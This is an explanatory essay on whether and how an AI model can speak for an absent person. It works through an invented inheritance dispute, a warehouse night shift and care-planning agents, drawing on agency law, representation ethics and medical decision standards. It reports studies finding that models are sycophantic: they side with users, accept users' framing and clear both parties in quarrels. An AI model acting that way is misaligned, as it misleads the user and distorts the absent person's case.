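# How an AI model should represent the interests of a specific absent person

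## Who asks, who is absent and who decides

People sometimes ask an AI model to speak for someone who is absent, such as a sister in a dispute over a house, colleagues who work at night, or a patient who can no longer talk. The model may have the person's messages or survey answers to go on, or almost nothing. Other people then read the model's words as that person's side, and somebody makes a decision. Lawyers, guardians and elected representatives have represented others for centuries, under rules about whom they serve and what they may say. AI developers have only begun to write such rules for their models.

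### Daniel, Mara and the house

In an invented case, Daniel and his sister Mara have inherited their mother's house. Daniel wants to sell, and a buyer has made an offer that expires on Friday. Mara is working on a ship and nobody can reach her for a month. As executor of the will, Daniel can sign the sale without her. On Tuesday he gives a model twelve of Mara's emails and asks it to "argue Mara's side".

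Only three of the emails mention the house. In the oldest, Mara wrote that she could not picture strangers in their mother's kitchen. Some months later, she complained about paying half the bill for the roof. In the latest, she asked Daniel not to decide anything about the house until they had talked. She wrote all three before the buyer appeared, so she never mentioned a price.

Daniel is the requester, the user who asks the model to speak. Mara is the represented person, whose side the model presents. Daniel is also the decision-maker, the person who decides after hearing the model. He chose the evidence too, so if Mara wrote a thirteenth email, the model will never see it. As the decision-maker, he may want someone to challenge him before Friday, or he may want to be able to tell Mara afterwards that he heard her side. If the siblings had left the decision to an aunt, Daniel would be only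 the requester, and a weak speech in Mara's name would suit him.

Mara has not asked for any of this and does not know that the conversation is taking place. Some people do choose a model in advance. AiF's *Жительница ОАЭ поручила ChatGPT помогать воспитывать сына после её смерти* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a woman in Abu Dhabi who instructed her son's guardians in her will to consult AI about his upbringing if she dies.

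Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how it wants them to behave in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document uses the word "principals" for the people whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests the model should merely take into account. On this scheme, Daniel is a principal and Mara is a third party. When Claude negotiates for a user, for instance, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Daniel is asking the model to take an unusual position for an advocate, representing a third party as a service to him in a matter where his interests and hers differ.

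### What the model has to go on

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its only specific information about Mara comes from Daniel's message, and it fills the gaps from general patterns in how people write about sisters, inheritances and old kitchens.

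A model's prompt is the text it receives, which here is Daniel's instruction and the emails. A company that builds an application on a model usually places its own instructions, the system prompt, before anything the user types, and the user often cannot see them. A prompt can also contain a persona, a description of a character whose voice and views the model is to take on. Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool to bring missing viewpoints into a student assembly and printed its prompts in *The Empty Chair*. In the system prompt, they told the model that it was an expert at identifying missing perspectives and asked for three detailed biographies of people absent from the discussion. A further prompt contained a transcript of the students' discussion and one of those biographies, which could be swapped for another to make the same model speak as someone else. It asked for the character's reflections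 in the first person and included the instruction "Do not be overly polite or positive."

Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a persona does. Developers continue the training on selected examples, which changes the model's internal numbers, and the new behaviour carries over into every later conversation. Anthropic has used fine-tuning to try to reduce sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice on their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. One common pattern was that Claude agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. To make new training data, the researchers wrote artificial conversations of this kind, had Claude produce two answers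 to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance as the one before it. Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not credit the whole improvement to the new data. The original failure is still the greatest risk to Mara, because she is the other party and the model has heard from her only through Daniel.

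### Four things Daniel might mean

People use phrases like "Argue Mara's side" loosely, so Daniel might want any of four things. The most natural reading is that he wants a case made on her behalf, but he might want a report of what she said, a prediction of what she would choose, or someone to settle with in her place. A good answer to one of these requests can be a bad answer to another.

If he wants the model to relay what Mara said, it should pick out the three passages, give their dates and point out that she wrote nothing about this offer. It should include the complaint about the roof, even though that helps Daniel, and add no reasons of its own. Anyone with the emails can then check the result line by line.

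A model arguing for Mara would instead lead with her request that they talk first, and say what the house seems to mean to her. It might add that a buyer who is keen this week could well agree to wait a month, and that Daniel loses little by asking. It could leave out the roof bill, or mention it only to answer it. Mara never said the buyer might wait, but an advocate may make that point as long as nobody takes it for hers. The model could therefore say "There is a good case for waiting", but "Mara thinks the buyer will wait" would be a made-up claim about her beliefs.

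Daniel may want to know what Mara would do if she could read the offer tonight. If so, the model should give him a forecast, with its reasons and how uncertain it is. The forecast may favour a sale, because the roof bill annoyed her, her feeling about the kitchen may have faded, and the price may be better than she would expect. Opening with these points would fail Mara if the model were acting as her advocate, but leaving them out of a forecast would mislead Daniel. Advocacy and forecasting are also tested differently. Mara could prove the forecast wrong when she comes ashore in a month, but her saying "I'd have sold" would not show that the argument for waiting was a bad one.

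Predicting a person's choice is also easy to confuse with judging what would be good for them, and one experiment suggests that confusing the two is harmful. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models vote on public policies for a hundred fictional Americans. In one condition the model acted as a delegate and predicted how the voter would vote. In the other it acted as a trustee, the role that Edmund Burke defended to the electors of Bristol in 1774. It estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", in the short and the long term, and voted for the option with the higher total. Each model had also given its own answer to every question without being assigned a voter.

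On policies where experts disagree, Claude Sonnet's delegate votes matched the model's own answer for 57% of voters. This rose to 72% when it voted as a trustee with most weight on the long term. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%. Where experts largely agree, as on vaccination, the trustee votes moved towards the experts, but the models' own answers already agreed with the experts, so this may be the same drift. The models are now old, and the voters were fictional, so there was no real person to say which vote was right. Even so, if Daniel asks what is best for Mara, he may get more of the model's opinions about houses and money than if he asks what she would choose. Courts and doctors have separate standards for a person's stated wishes, likely choice and welfare, partly because these differ so often.

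Or Daniel might ask the model to play Mara and agree terms with him. The model's reply would then be a step in a negotiation. It might refuse, ask for first refusal if the buyer drops out, or accept on condition that Daniel pays the whole roof bill. Developers already build stand-ins that act during live events. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting delegate that chooses when to speak as well as what to say. But Mara's emails give nobody the power to bargain for her, so even a model that could predict her perfectly could not agree to terms on her behalf. Low and Duys built a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent people, and even they grant, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, that an agent can know a person's preferences and still lack the authority to act on them.

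Legal thinking gives another reason to separate arguing from deciding. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the principle that people affected by a decision should have the chance to present arguments, and that the decision-maker should be open to those arguments but exercise their own judgment. When the model argues for Mara and Daniel decides, she gets a rough version of this opportunity to be heard, although Daniel stands to gain from the sale. If the model instead plays Mara and reaches an agreement with Daniel, he gets what looks like her consent.

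### The night shift

Suppose a warehouse manager wants to replace fixed night work with rotating shifts, and asks a model to speak for the night shift at the planning meeting. Fourteen people work nights. The meeting is at two in the afternoon, when they are asleep. The manager pastes in comments from nine of them, taken from a staff survey. Five want to keep fixed nights, three for the extra pay and two because they look after children during the day. Three others sleep badly and would welcome rotation. One wrote only about parking. The remaining five did not answer the survey.

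The request is worded as if the night shift had a single position. To relay the shift's view accurately, the model has to report the range of opinion and how many workers have not given one, because "the night shift wants to keep fixed nights" is based on the views of five of the fourteen. If the model argues for the majority, it also argues against the three who cannot sleep, whom it is equally supposed to represent. To forecast the shift's response, it would have to predict how the fourteen would vote. Their average would be a worker mildly in favour of fixed nights, who may not resemble anyone on the shift. To make a deal on their behalf, the model would need a rule for combining fourteen wishes into one. Majority vote and protection for whoever would suffer most could give opposite results, and the workers have not agreed to either rule.

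A persona makes this worse by presenting a group as one person. Fulay and Roy tried their tool with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making a campus greener. It often generated personas of local shopkeepers and of the university staff who would have to carry out the plans. The students said that it raised points they had missed, and some used the personas' questions for an expert panel. They also found much of the output too general, and one warned that such a tool could "actually stifle diverse voices" by standing in for real ones. Yet they discussed what Tony, a small-business owner the model had invented from a transcript of their own conversation, could realistically care about, somewhat as if he were real. Fulay and Roy did not ask any shopkeepers or university staff whether the personas represented them, so the trial is evidence that a model can get a group thinking about absent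 people, but it doesn't show whether the model describes them correctly.

The manager at least has nine real comments. Unlike Daniel, the manager could also hold the meeting at nine in the evening.

### Fidelity, honesty and the model's own values

Whichever task the requester has in mind, a model that speaks for an absent person should put her side as she would want it put. For Mara, that includes points the model would not make for itself. The model also owes honesty to Daniel, who will act on what he reads, and to Mara, whose name is on it. These duties conflict here. Askell and colleagues count selective emphasis as a form of deception, but they also hold that a persuasive essay is not a lie when the user has asked for one, since both sides know that the model is not giving its own view. An argument for Mara that deliberately leaves out the roof bill deceives Daniel if he takes it for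 a fair picture of his sister, but not if he takes it for advocacy.

The model also has its own values, by which developers mean the standards that training has built, more or less reliably, into its behaviour. Anthropic uses its constitution in training to instil these standards. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the change. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. These values seldom conflict in an ordinary chat, but they may in Daniel's case, because the intent the model can read most easily is his, while the person affected is Mara.

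Suppose the model reads the twelve emails and concludes that Mara would be better off selling. The house is empty, the roof will need more work, and she could use the money. If the model quietly weakens her case for her own good, it betrays her and misleads Daniel, who asked for the real argument. If it argues at full strength, it may help bring about the result it thinks is worse for her. If it argues at full strength and then adds its own opinion, it gives Daniel, who already wanted to sell, his best reason to ignore Mara, even though it was supposed to be arguing for her.

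## What gives a model standing to speak for someone

Mara never asked the model to argue for her. If she had asked a friend in writing to speak for her about the house, Daniel would have to treat the friend's words as more or less hers. The model has only emails that she wrote to somebody else, so Daniel could fairly ask why he should count its arguments as her side.

### Who appointed the speaker

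Authorisation is permission to speak or act for a person, given by someone entitled to give it. It usually covers only some subjects, and whoever gave it can usually withdraw it. Whether a model has authorisation depends on who asked it to represent the person.

In the simplest case, the person appoints the model herself. The woman in Abu Dhabi who wrote AI into her will came close, but she gave it the lesser role of advising her son's guardians rather than speaking for her. An institution can also appoint a speaker, as a court does when it names a guardian for a child. The court's choice counts because the law gives the court power over the child's affairs, and few institutions have similar power. The warehouse company can decide who talks at its planning meeting, but it cannot make that speaker the night shift's representative, just as it cannot pick the shift's union delegate.

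Daniel is acting alone in asking a model to speak for Mara. He is an heir to the house and has good reason to want to hear her case, but neither gives him the right to choose who speaks for her. A request from someone with no place in the decision would be worse. For example, the buyer's estate agent might paste Mara's public posts into a model and send Daniel the result to persuade him that she would welcome a sale.

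Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, has precise terms for the authority that is missing here. The principal is the person the agent acts for, a narrower meaning than Anthropic's. An agent has actual authority to do something when the principal's words or conduct lead the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants it done. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. For example, a firm that makes someone its purchasing manager may have to pay for what he orders, even if it privately told him not to order anything.

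Both kinds of authority depend on something the principal did, and Mara has done nothing. She has told the model nothing, and she has told Daniel nothing about the model. Daniel cannot grant authority on her behalf, and the model cannot gain it by announcing that it speaks for her. Daniel also could not claim that appearances misled him, since he created them. If an aunt were deciding instead, Daniel might well mislead her, but Mara would still not be bound. Lawyers have traditionally regarded software as a tool of whoever runs it, so in law what the model says for Mara is closer to Daniel's own speech.

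Mara could change this afterwards. If she comes ashore, learns what happened and adopts something the model said for her, lawyers would call that ratification. She could also reject all of it. Daniel would have to show it to her before she could do either.

### Speaking for people who never chose you

Many people speak for others without this kind of authorisation, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) asks whether this is ever valid and by what criteria, particularly when the speaker is unlike the people spoken for or more privileged than they are. She starts with academics like herself, who theorise about other people's needs on the strength of their posts. She argues that audiences hear the same words differently depending on who says them, so a privileged speaker can push aside the people she means to help, even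 when she describes them correctly. Alcoff still rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because it would leave many wrongs unopposed. She wants speakers to examine why they wish to speak, how their own position changes the message, how they will answer for it and what effects it will have.

The question about effects raises a problem for Daniel's request. Even an accurate, polished speech on Mara's behalf could work against her if it leaves him feeling that he has listened and makes him more comfortable signing on Friday.

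In *Democracy within, justice without*, the Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin (2022) defines an informal political representative as someone who speaks or acts for an individual or group without having been systematically elected or selected. On her account, the audience creates the representative by treating a speaker as speaking for others. In 1895 Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced Booker T. Washington to a mixed audience in Atlanta as a representative of Black Americans, though they had not elected him. The crowd accepted him as one, and two presidents later sought his advice on race relations. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, among his fiercest critics, called him the recognised spokesman of ten million people.

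If a speaker becomes a representative because an audience treats her as one, she cannot appoint herself and cannot always refuse the role. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) describes people who end up in the role despite their protests or without knowing it. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom outsiders keep treating as a group's spokespersons even though the group and the people themselves deny it. A model can take the common precaution of saying at the start that it does not represent Mara, but Daniel can still treat it as her representative.

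Informal representatives can also gain authorisation after they begin to act. In December 1955, Martin Luther King and two colleagues decided, with no mandate, that Black residents of Montgomery should boycott the city's buses. They put the idea to a meeting of community leaders, and volunteers took leaflets from door to door. The organisers had hoped for 60% participation and got almost 100%. Salkin counts that participation as an act of authorisation. Mara can't authorise a model in a comparable way until her ship docks.

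Salkin warns that an unchosen speaker may be inaccurate, may make a varied group look uniform, or may talk as though able to commit people who never agreed. The speaker may also concede too much. Du Bois complained that white Southerners were only too glad to treat Washington's modest requests as everything Black Americans wanted. To keep such speakers in check, Salkin argues, representatives must consult the people they speak for, tell them what was said and why, welcome their criticism, and train rivals so that the group doesn't depend on one speaker. She calls these duties "democracy within". A second set, "justice without", requires representatives to use their platform against the group's oppression. When the two conflict, democracy within comes first unless the group has authorised the speaker, has other speakers to rely on, or, rarely, is in desperate need.

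Salkin makes these arguments about oppressed and marginalised groups, who often have nobody else to speak for them. The night shift might qualify at a stretch, but Mara, an heir to a house, does not. One of Salkin's reasons still applies to Mara, which is that the speaker influences how others see someone who cannot correct that impression. Mara will be unable to correct it for the next month.

Salkin requires only a best effort to consult people and accepts proxies when the people themselves are out of reach, so Daniel could ring Mara's closest friend before Friday. She also holds that the harder it is to consult people beforehand, the stronger the duty to let them object afterwards. The model should therefore write its speech for Mara so that Daniel can forward it to her, marking the emails it relied on so that she can say where it went wrong. In an ordinary chat, the model cannot ring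 the friend or be there when Mara reads the transcript. It can only ask Daniel to do so, and the duties fall largely on him.

### Should an unauthorised model decline?

One answer is that the model should not be making the speech in the first place. The argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever speaks for Mara in a dispute affects how others see her position and what they decide.
2. Mara is entitled to control who does this, so it requires either her permission or a power over her affairs that the law has given to someone else.
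3. She has given no permission, and Daniel's power as executor extends to the house and not to her opinions.
4. A model should not do something that requires permission when nobody entitled to give it has done so.

The model should therefore decline, and suggest that Daniel wait for his sister.

The first premise is true, and becomes more so as models get more persuasive. The third is hard to dispute, and the fourth is close to a truism. The argument depends mostly on the second, which forbids too much as it stands. A friend who says over dinner that Mara would hate to lose that kitchen has not wronged her. Neighbours write to the council about an old man's broken lift without asking him, and he is usually grateful. People do resent it when a stranger accepts terms for them, makes concessions in their name, or invents their opinions. The premise is plausible for those acts, but much less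 so for offering a decision-maker reasons on someone's side.

The usual reply to the whole argument is that if the model stays silent, the absent person has no voice. Daniel can sign on Friday whatever the model does. If it declines to speak for Mara, he decides with his own case fresh in his mind and three old emails from her somewhere in his inbox. Salkin defends informal representation in the same way. She thinks its risks are justified only if the people represented need it and stand to benefit from it.

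Both conditions depend on the alternatives. Mara's need is real, because nobody can reach her before the offer expires. The night workers' need is weaker, because the manager could move the meeting. If the manager says the workers would have no voice without the model, that is true only because the manager has chosen not to move it.

Even Mara may not benefit. A weak speech could leave her worse off than silence, because Daniel could treat it as proof that he had heard her. A speech that gives ground could do more lasting damage, as Du Bois complained of Washington on a much larger scale. If the model ends by suggesting that Mara might settle for first refusal, Daniel has a fallback position for his sister that she never took, and she may find it hard to ask for more when she returns.

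On balance, the reply works in Mara's case, but it justifies less than people tend to want. It supports a model giving Daniel the reasons on her side, drawn from what she wrote, as long as he knows that she has authorised none of it. It doesn't justify accepting an offer for her or naming her price. It also doesn't help the estate agent, who wants Mara's apparent consent and doesn't care whether she is heard.

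### The requester's stake

A lawyer acting for Daniel in the sale could not normally argue Mara's side too, and certainly not without telling them both. The model is in roughly the same position, because it takes instructions from Daniel, who gains if the argument for Mara is weak. Models also tend to agree with their users.

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues have run the most relevant tests. They study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image instead of giving warranted criticism. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the voters had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict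 on each version. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the quarrels. GPT-4o may have given some wrongdoers better excuses than they really had, but a real wrongdoer would do that too. If Mara had been the user, the model might have told her that she was right.

Newer models still do this. In November 2026, Klem and Peters repeated the test in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 pairs on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through its public website and through the API, which developers use to call a model from their own programs. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in 43% on its website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through the API. Klem and Peters could not establish the cause, though they suspect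 that hidden instructions on the websites make the models warmer. Most earlier studies used the API, so their figures may not describe what Daniel would see in an app.

They also looked at framing, meaning whether a model accepts the user's description of the situation without question, using 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. ChatGPT's rate of acceptance was 29.9 points higher on the website than through the API. Accepting the user's framing may be the greater danger for Mara. If Daniel mentions that his sister has always been sentimental about an empty house, the model may argue energetically for her as he describes her and overlook that she asked to talk first.

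Flattery of this kind can also change what users intend to do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the one closest to Daniel's situation, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a model that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of their conduct. Compared with people who got the disapproving model, those who got the endorsing one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

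The other two experiments used imagined quarrels and found larger effects. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. No group received a neutral reply, so these numbers measure the difference between flattery and criticism, and the difference between flattery and an ordinary reply may be smaller.

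The endorsing replies mentioned the absent person's perspective less often. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason users became less willing to make peace. Participants also frequently called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so Daniel could come away from such a conversation more sure of himself and convinced that he had heard both sides.

None of these experiments asked a model to speak for the absent party, and doing so could change the result. Daniel has explicitly asked for opposition, so a good case for Mara is the answer that pleases him, at least on the surface. His request might remove the bias, or it might lead the model to make a case that sounds sincere but is easy for him to rebut. Given the evidence on framing, it is reasonable to worry more about whose account of the facts the model uses than about which side it takes.

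Developers cannot fix this simply by making models more suspicious of users. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method to address the problem, warns that a model trained to push back may start criticising users who did nothing wrong. Daniel may be a fair brother making a good offer. The model can protect Mara without accusing him by building her case from her own sentences and leaving out his descriptions of her. It can also ask whether there are other emails and who will decide. Daniel can use the test from *ELEPHANT* by describing the dispute in a new conversation as though he were Mara and seeing whether the verdict changes.

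### When a simulated voice replaces asking

The argument from silence applies only when nobody can ask the absent person. When somebody can, a simulated voice may become an easy excuse not to. Fulay and Roy worried about this when they tried out their tool in the student assembly. They named the tool after the empty chair that some therapists use to stand for an absent person. The idea for it came from an earlier assembly, where students struggled to play set characters convincingly.

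The trial took up one hour of the three-day event. Four small groups first drafted questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their talk. Facilitators then used it to generate absent characters, and the students read out the biographies, chose a character and discussed the objections the model had written for that character. In a survey afterwards, they rated the tool highest for starting discussion about missing perspectives. One student called it "blind spots on demand". They thought less of the questions it drafted and dropped most of them, keeping a few about the cost of green policies to small businesses. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly. Fulay and Roy do not attribute this to the tool, because the students had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group.

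The students particularly valued the objections and missing points that the tool raised, and some also liked the life stories. A biography attached an abstract objection to a character with a shop and bills to pay, and one student wanted to hear from a local business owner because the character resembled "people like my mom". Another would have preferred a list of missing points with no character attached, since a full persona suggests that AI can represent a viewpoint perfectly. These reactions are hard to reconcile because the detail that made the students care about a shopkeeper also made it easier to forget that no real shopkeeper had raised the objection.

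After reading the words of a different persona, an invented facilities worker, one student said that such a viewpoint was valuable because those workers know where waste occurs. Facilities workers do know this, but the model does not. It can draw on general writing about universities to make the point that maintenance staff see waste that managers miss, but it cannot identify which building heats an empty lecture hall all weekend. To learn that, someone would have had to ask the university's own maintenance staff.

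Fulay and Roy therefore recommend presenting the tool as a way to start a discussion rather than as the embodiment of a person or community. One reason is that organisers might stop recruiting people with different views once a machine can imitate them. A poor imitation could also lower a group's opinion of the real people, who have no control over how the model portrays them. One facilitator suggested calling the exercise role-play, because everyone knows how to interpret that. The label may not be enough, because audiences readily treat a speaker as a representative.

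In the warehouse, the manager is tempted to skip the meeting mostly because using a model is quicker and easier. The model can write an articulate speech for the night shift in under a minute, while a meeting at nine in the evening means overtime and possibly an argument. Once the speech is in the minutes, the meeting seems redundant. A model could make it harder to replace the meeting by writing something visibly unfinished. Besides giving the split in the survey and its gaps, it could list what only the workers can tell the manager, such as whether the parents among them could find childcare on a rotating shift. The manager could still ignore the list, but would then find it harder to say that the shift had been consulted.

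### An agent that people train themselves

A model's standing changes when the person it represents sets it up. Kenny Choo and his team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built a prototype called ACPAgent for advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, 15 people took part in four workshops. They told the agent which activities they valued, what they wanted from their care and what they would give up for more time. They then worked through five cases, from a treatable infection to terminal illness and a family conflict. They made their own choice in each case before seeing the agent's recommendation, and between rounds they could argue with the agent and adjust their preferences.

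These people had most of what Mara lacks. They chose to take part, supplied the evidence themselves, saw what the agent would say and could correct it. In Salkin's terms, consultation and criticism came before representation.

The participants agreed with the agent in 86.7% of decisions. Choo warns against treating this as a success rate, because people may have deferred to the agent, or the model may have been agreeable. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed someone's first choice and the person then accepted its reasoning. If the agreement figure includes those changes of mind, the agent matched people's original choices only about three-quarters of the time. The remaining disagreements were often about guilt towards family, the cost of care and the real odds of recovery, all of which the model handled poorly.

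The changes of mind also make the authorisation less clear. One participant said that the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling". That helps someone trying to write down what she would want at the end of her life. But if the agent supplies the words, some of the opinions may come from the agent too, and years later it could repeat them to a doctor as her settled wishes. Choo's team calls this authorship blur, and wants such agents to show their reasoning and keep a log of what they store. A dated log would at least let a doctor see whether the patient held a preference before the agent argued for it.

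Under the traditional legal rule, even a clearly appointed agent loses authority when the principal loses the capacity to decide, which is why many legislatures created lasting powers of attorney. Care-planning documents like those ACPAgent would rely on are also not yet binding. Choo's team considered roles for AI ranging from helping people work out their values to acting as a full proxy, and thought the most promising was an advocate that reinforces a person's wishes and leaves the judgement to humans.

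Choo defends the project with a version of the argument from silence. He says that without such an agent, a growing number of people would have no one to speak for them, or only a stranger. Mara's situation is less bleak, since she will be back in a month. But if she had trained an agent before she sailed, she would have decided which emails it saw.

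## Wishes, likely choices and best interests

Even if Mara had trained an agent before she sailed, she would have had to tell it what to do once her words no longer fitted the situation. It could repeat them, work out what she would say now, or argue for whatever would do her the most good. Doctors and judges face the same choice with patients who cannot decide for themselves, and they have a standard for each option.

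### Three standards, three briefs

A person's expressed wishes are what she has said or written that she wants. In medicine, they carry the most weight in an advance directive, an instruction that a patient leaves for a time when she can no longer decide. Substituted judgment means trying to reach the decision she would make in the present circumstances if she were able. Following the best interests standard means looking for what would be good for her, whether or not she would choose it.

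According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, lawyers have traditionally judged best interests generically, by what a "reasonable" person would want and by goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. They did so mainly because they used the standard when they knew little about the patient. The standard does not require a generic view. Getting what they care about is part of what is good for most people, so a careful judgment of Mara's interests would include her feelings about the kitchen without treating them as decisive.

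A small change to Mara's case separates the three standards. Suppose her oldest email was blunter and told Daniel never to sell. Suppose also that since she sailed, a surveyor has found rot under the roof she and Daniel paid to repair, and her half of the new bill would take most of her savings. She doesn't know about the rot and would probably change her mind if she did. Selling would leave her better off.

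A model that keeps to Mara's expressed wishes argues against any sale. It quotes the email and adds her later request that Daniel decide nothing until they have talked. If Daniel replies with the surveyor's report, the model can admit that Mara has not seen it, but it should not concede the point for her.

Under substituted judgment, the model argues for the kind of sale Mara would probably accept, which may not be Friday's. She could not picture strangers in the kitchen, so she might take less money from a cousin. She also resented the first roof bill and would probably want to know whether the roofer is refunding any of it. The model should present these to Daniel as things she would probably care about, not as terms, because nobody has authorised it to offer any.

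Under best interests, the model argues for the highest price from a reliable buyer, and that probably means signing on Friday.

Two of these briefs favour selling, as Daniel did before he asked. But the news about the roof weakens "never sell" much more than it weakens Mara's request to talk first. The rot gives her a reason to change her mind about the house, but no obvious reason to want Daniel to decide without her.

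### The argument from autonomy

Medical ethicists usually put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, and their argument begins with patients who can still decide. Doctors must accept a competent adult's refusal of an operation, even if they think it would save her. Her autonomy, meaning her authority to run her life by her own values, outweighs their concern for her welfare.

The next premise is that she keeps this claim when she loses the ability to decide, so a stroke, for example, does not entitle other people to run her life by their values. Most of the argument depends on the step after that, which is that others can still respect her autonomy by making the decision she would have made. If they can also find out reasonably well what she would have decided, they should make that decision, and turn to her best interests only when they know too little about her.

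In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) separate the factual question in this argument, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Even a perfect predictor would answer only the factual question.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the standard view that substituted judgment gets its moral force from autonomy, though they acknowledge a recent argument that none of its force comes from there. They also point out that people widely agree on giving at least some weight to what a patient valued when she last had capacity, even in cultures that care more about family harmony.

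The argument is weaker for Mara than for a patient who has lost capacity. She is away at sea but can still decide for herself, so respect for her autonomy favours waiting a month over relying on anyone's guess. She also inherited the house jointly with Daniel, whereas no relative shares a patient's say over her own body. Mara's autonomy therefore gives her authority over her own share and a strong claim to be heard about the rest.

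### Is there an answer to predict?

If Mara learned about the rot tonight, her decision might depend on whether she read the report alone in her cabin or heard about it from Daniel, and on whether he began with the repair bill or the buyer. If she would refuse in one case and agree in the other, there is no single thing she "would choose", and a thirteenth email would not change that. Wilkinson and colleagues report a similar worry from critics of preference prediction, who say that people often form their preferences in response to a situation rather than already having them.

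One solution is to specify which imagined choice counts. Schwan, a critic, asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the one most consistent with her values and commitments. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that it should aim at the second. For example, they would not withhold a drip from a patient because a morbid fear of needles might have led her to refuse it.

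This narrows the range of answers, but somebody must still separate the person's values from her fears. Mara's feeling about the kitchen could be a commitment to her mother's memory, or it could be grief that will pass. If the model treats it as grief, it will predict a sale. It is then close to deciding what is good for her while calling the result her choice.

### A prediction is not a choice

Even a perfect prediction of Mara's choice would not be her consent. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is a choice the patient has already made, not only good evidence of what the patient would choose. Funer and Hempeler conclude that predictions deserve less weight than deliberate instructions, both because they are less certain and because an inferred preference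 has less moral force than a decision the patient made.

Defenders of prediction can accept this ranking, and Earp's group does. It is harder to tell which of a person's words were decisions. An angry "never sell" in an email to a brother is hardly an advance directive, because Mara did not write it to govern what should happen while she was away. Her request that Daniel decide nothing before they talk comes much closer, because it was an instruction to the person who could carry it out and it covered this situation. A model should therefore give the request more weight than the angry remark, even though both are in her emails.

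### When the earlier person and the present one disagree

Philosophers have argued most about people with dementia. Imagine a woman who prizes her intellect and signs a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Years later she has the disease and no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music. If she catches pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

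The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have followed the directive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which are people's interests in having what they value come about. Critical interests can outlast the person's awareness of them. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thought that avoiding what the woman saw as an undignified end was still her most important interest, although she could no longer understand it. Because she had lost the capacity to act from conviction or a sense of self, he thought her present pleasures could not override that interest.

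Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's life from then on. It may be sad that the patient's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but nobody can go back and fulfil them. Dresser also questioned whether a patient who has changed so much is still the person who signed the directive. If not, the directive lets one person control another's life.

Several philosophers have since defended the present patient without going that far. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, such as their families, even when they are too confused to act on those values. She thinks a surrogate, the person who decides for the patient, should help them do so. Seana Shiffrin would protect a patient's ability to make choices and exercise her will, even if she has lost deeper convictions. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority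 of Advance Directives* directly challenges the argument from autonomy, claiming that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now. The later article *Advance Directives* proposes replacing the conflict between autonomy and welfare with one principle, determining what is authentic to the patient.

Dworkin's boat example shows that past interests can matter. But preserving the boat doesn't harm its dead owner, whereas the woman in the garden would lose her life. When a patient still clearly cares about people and things, Jaworska's argument is stronger.

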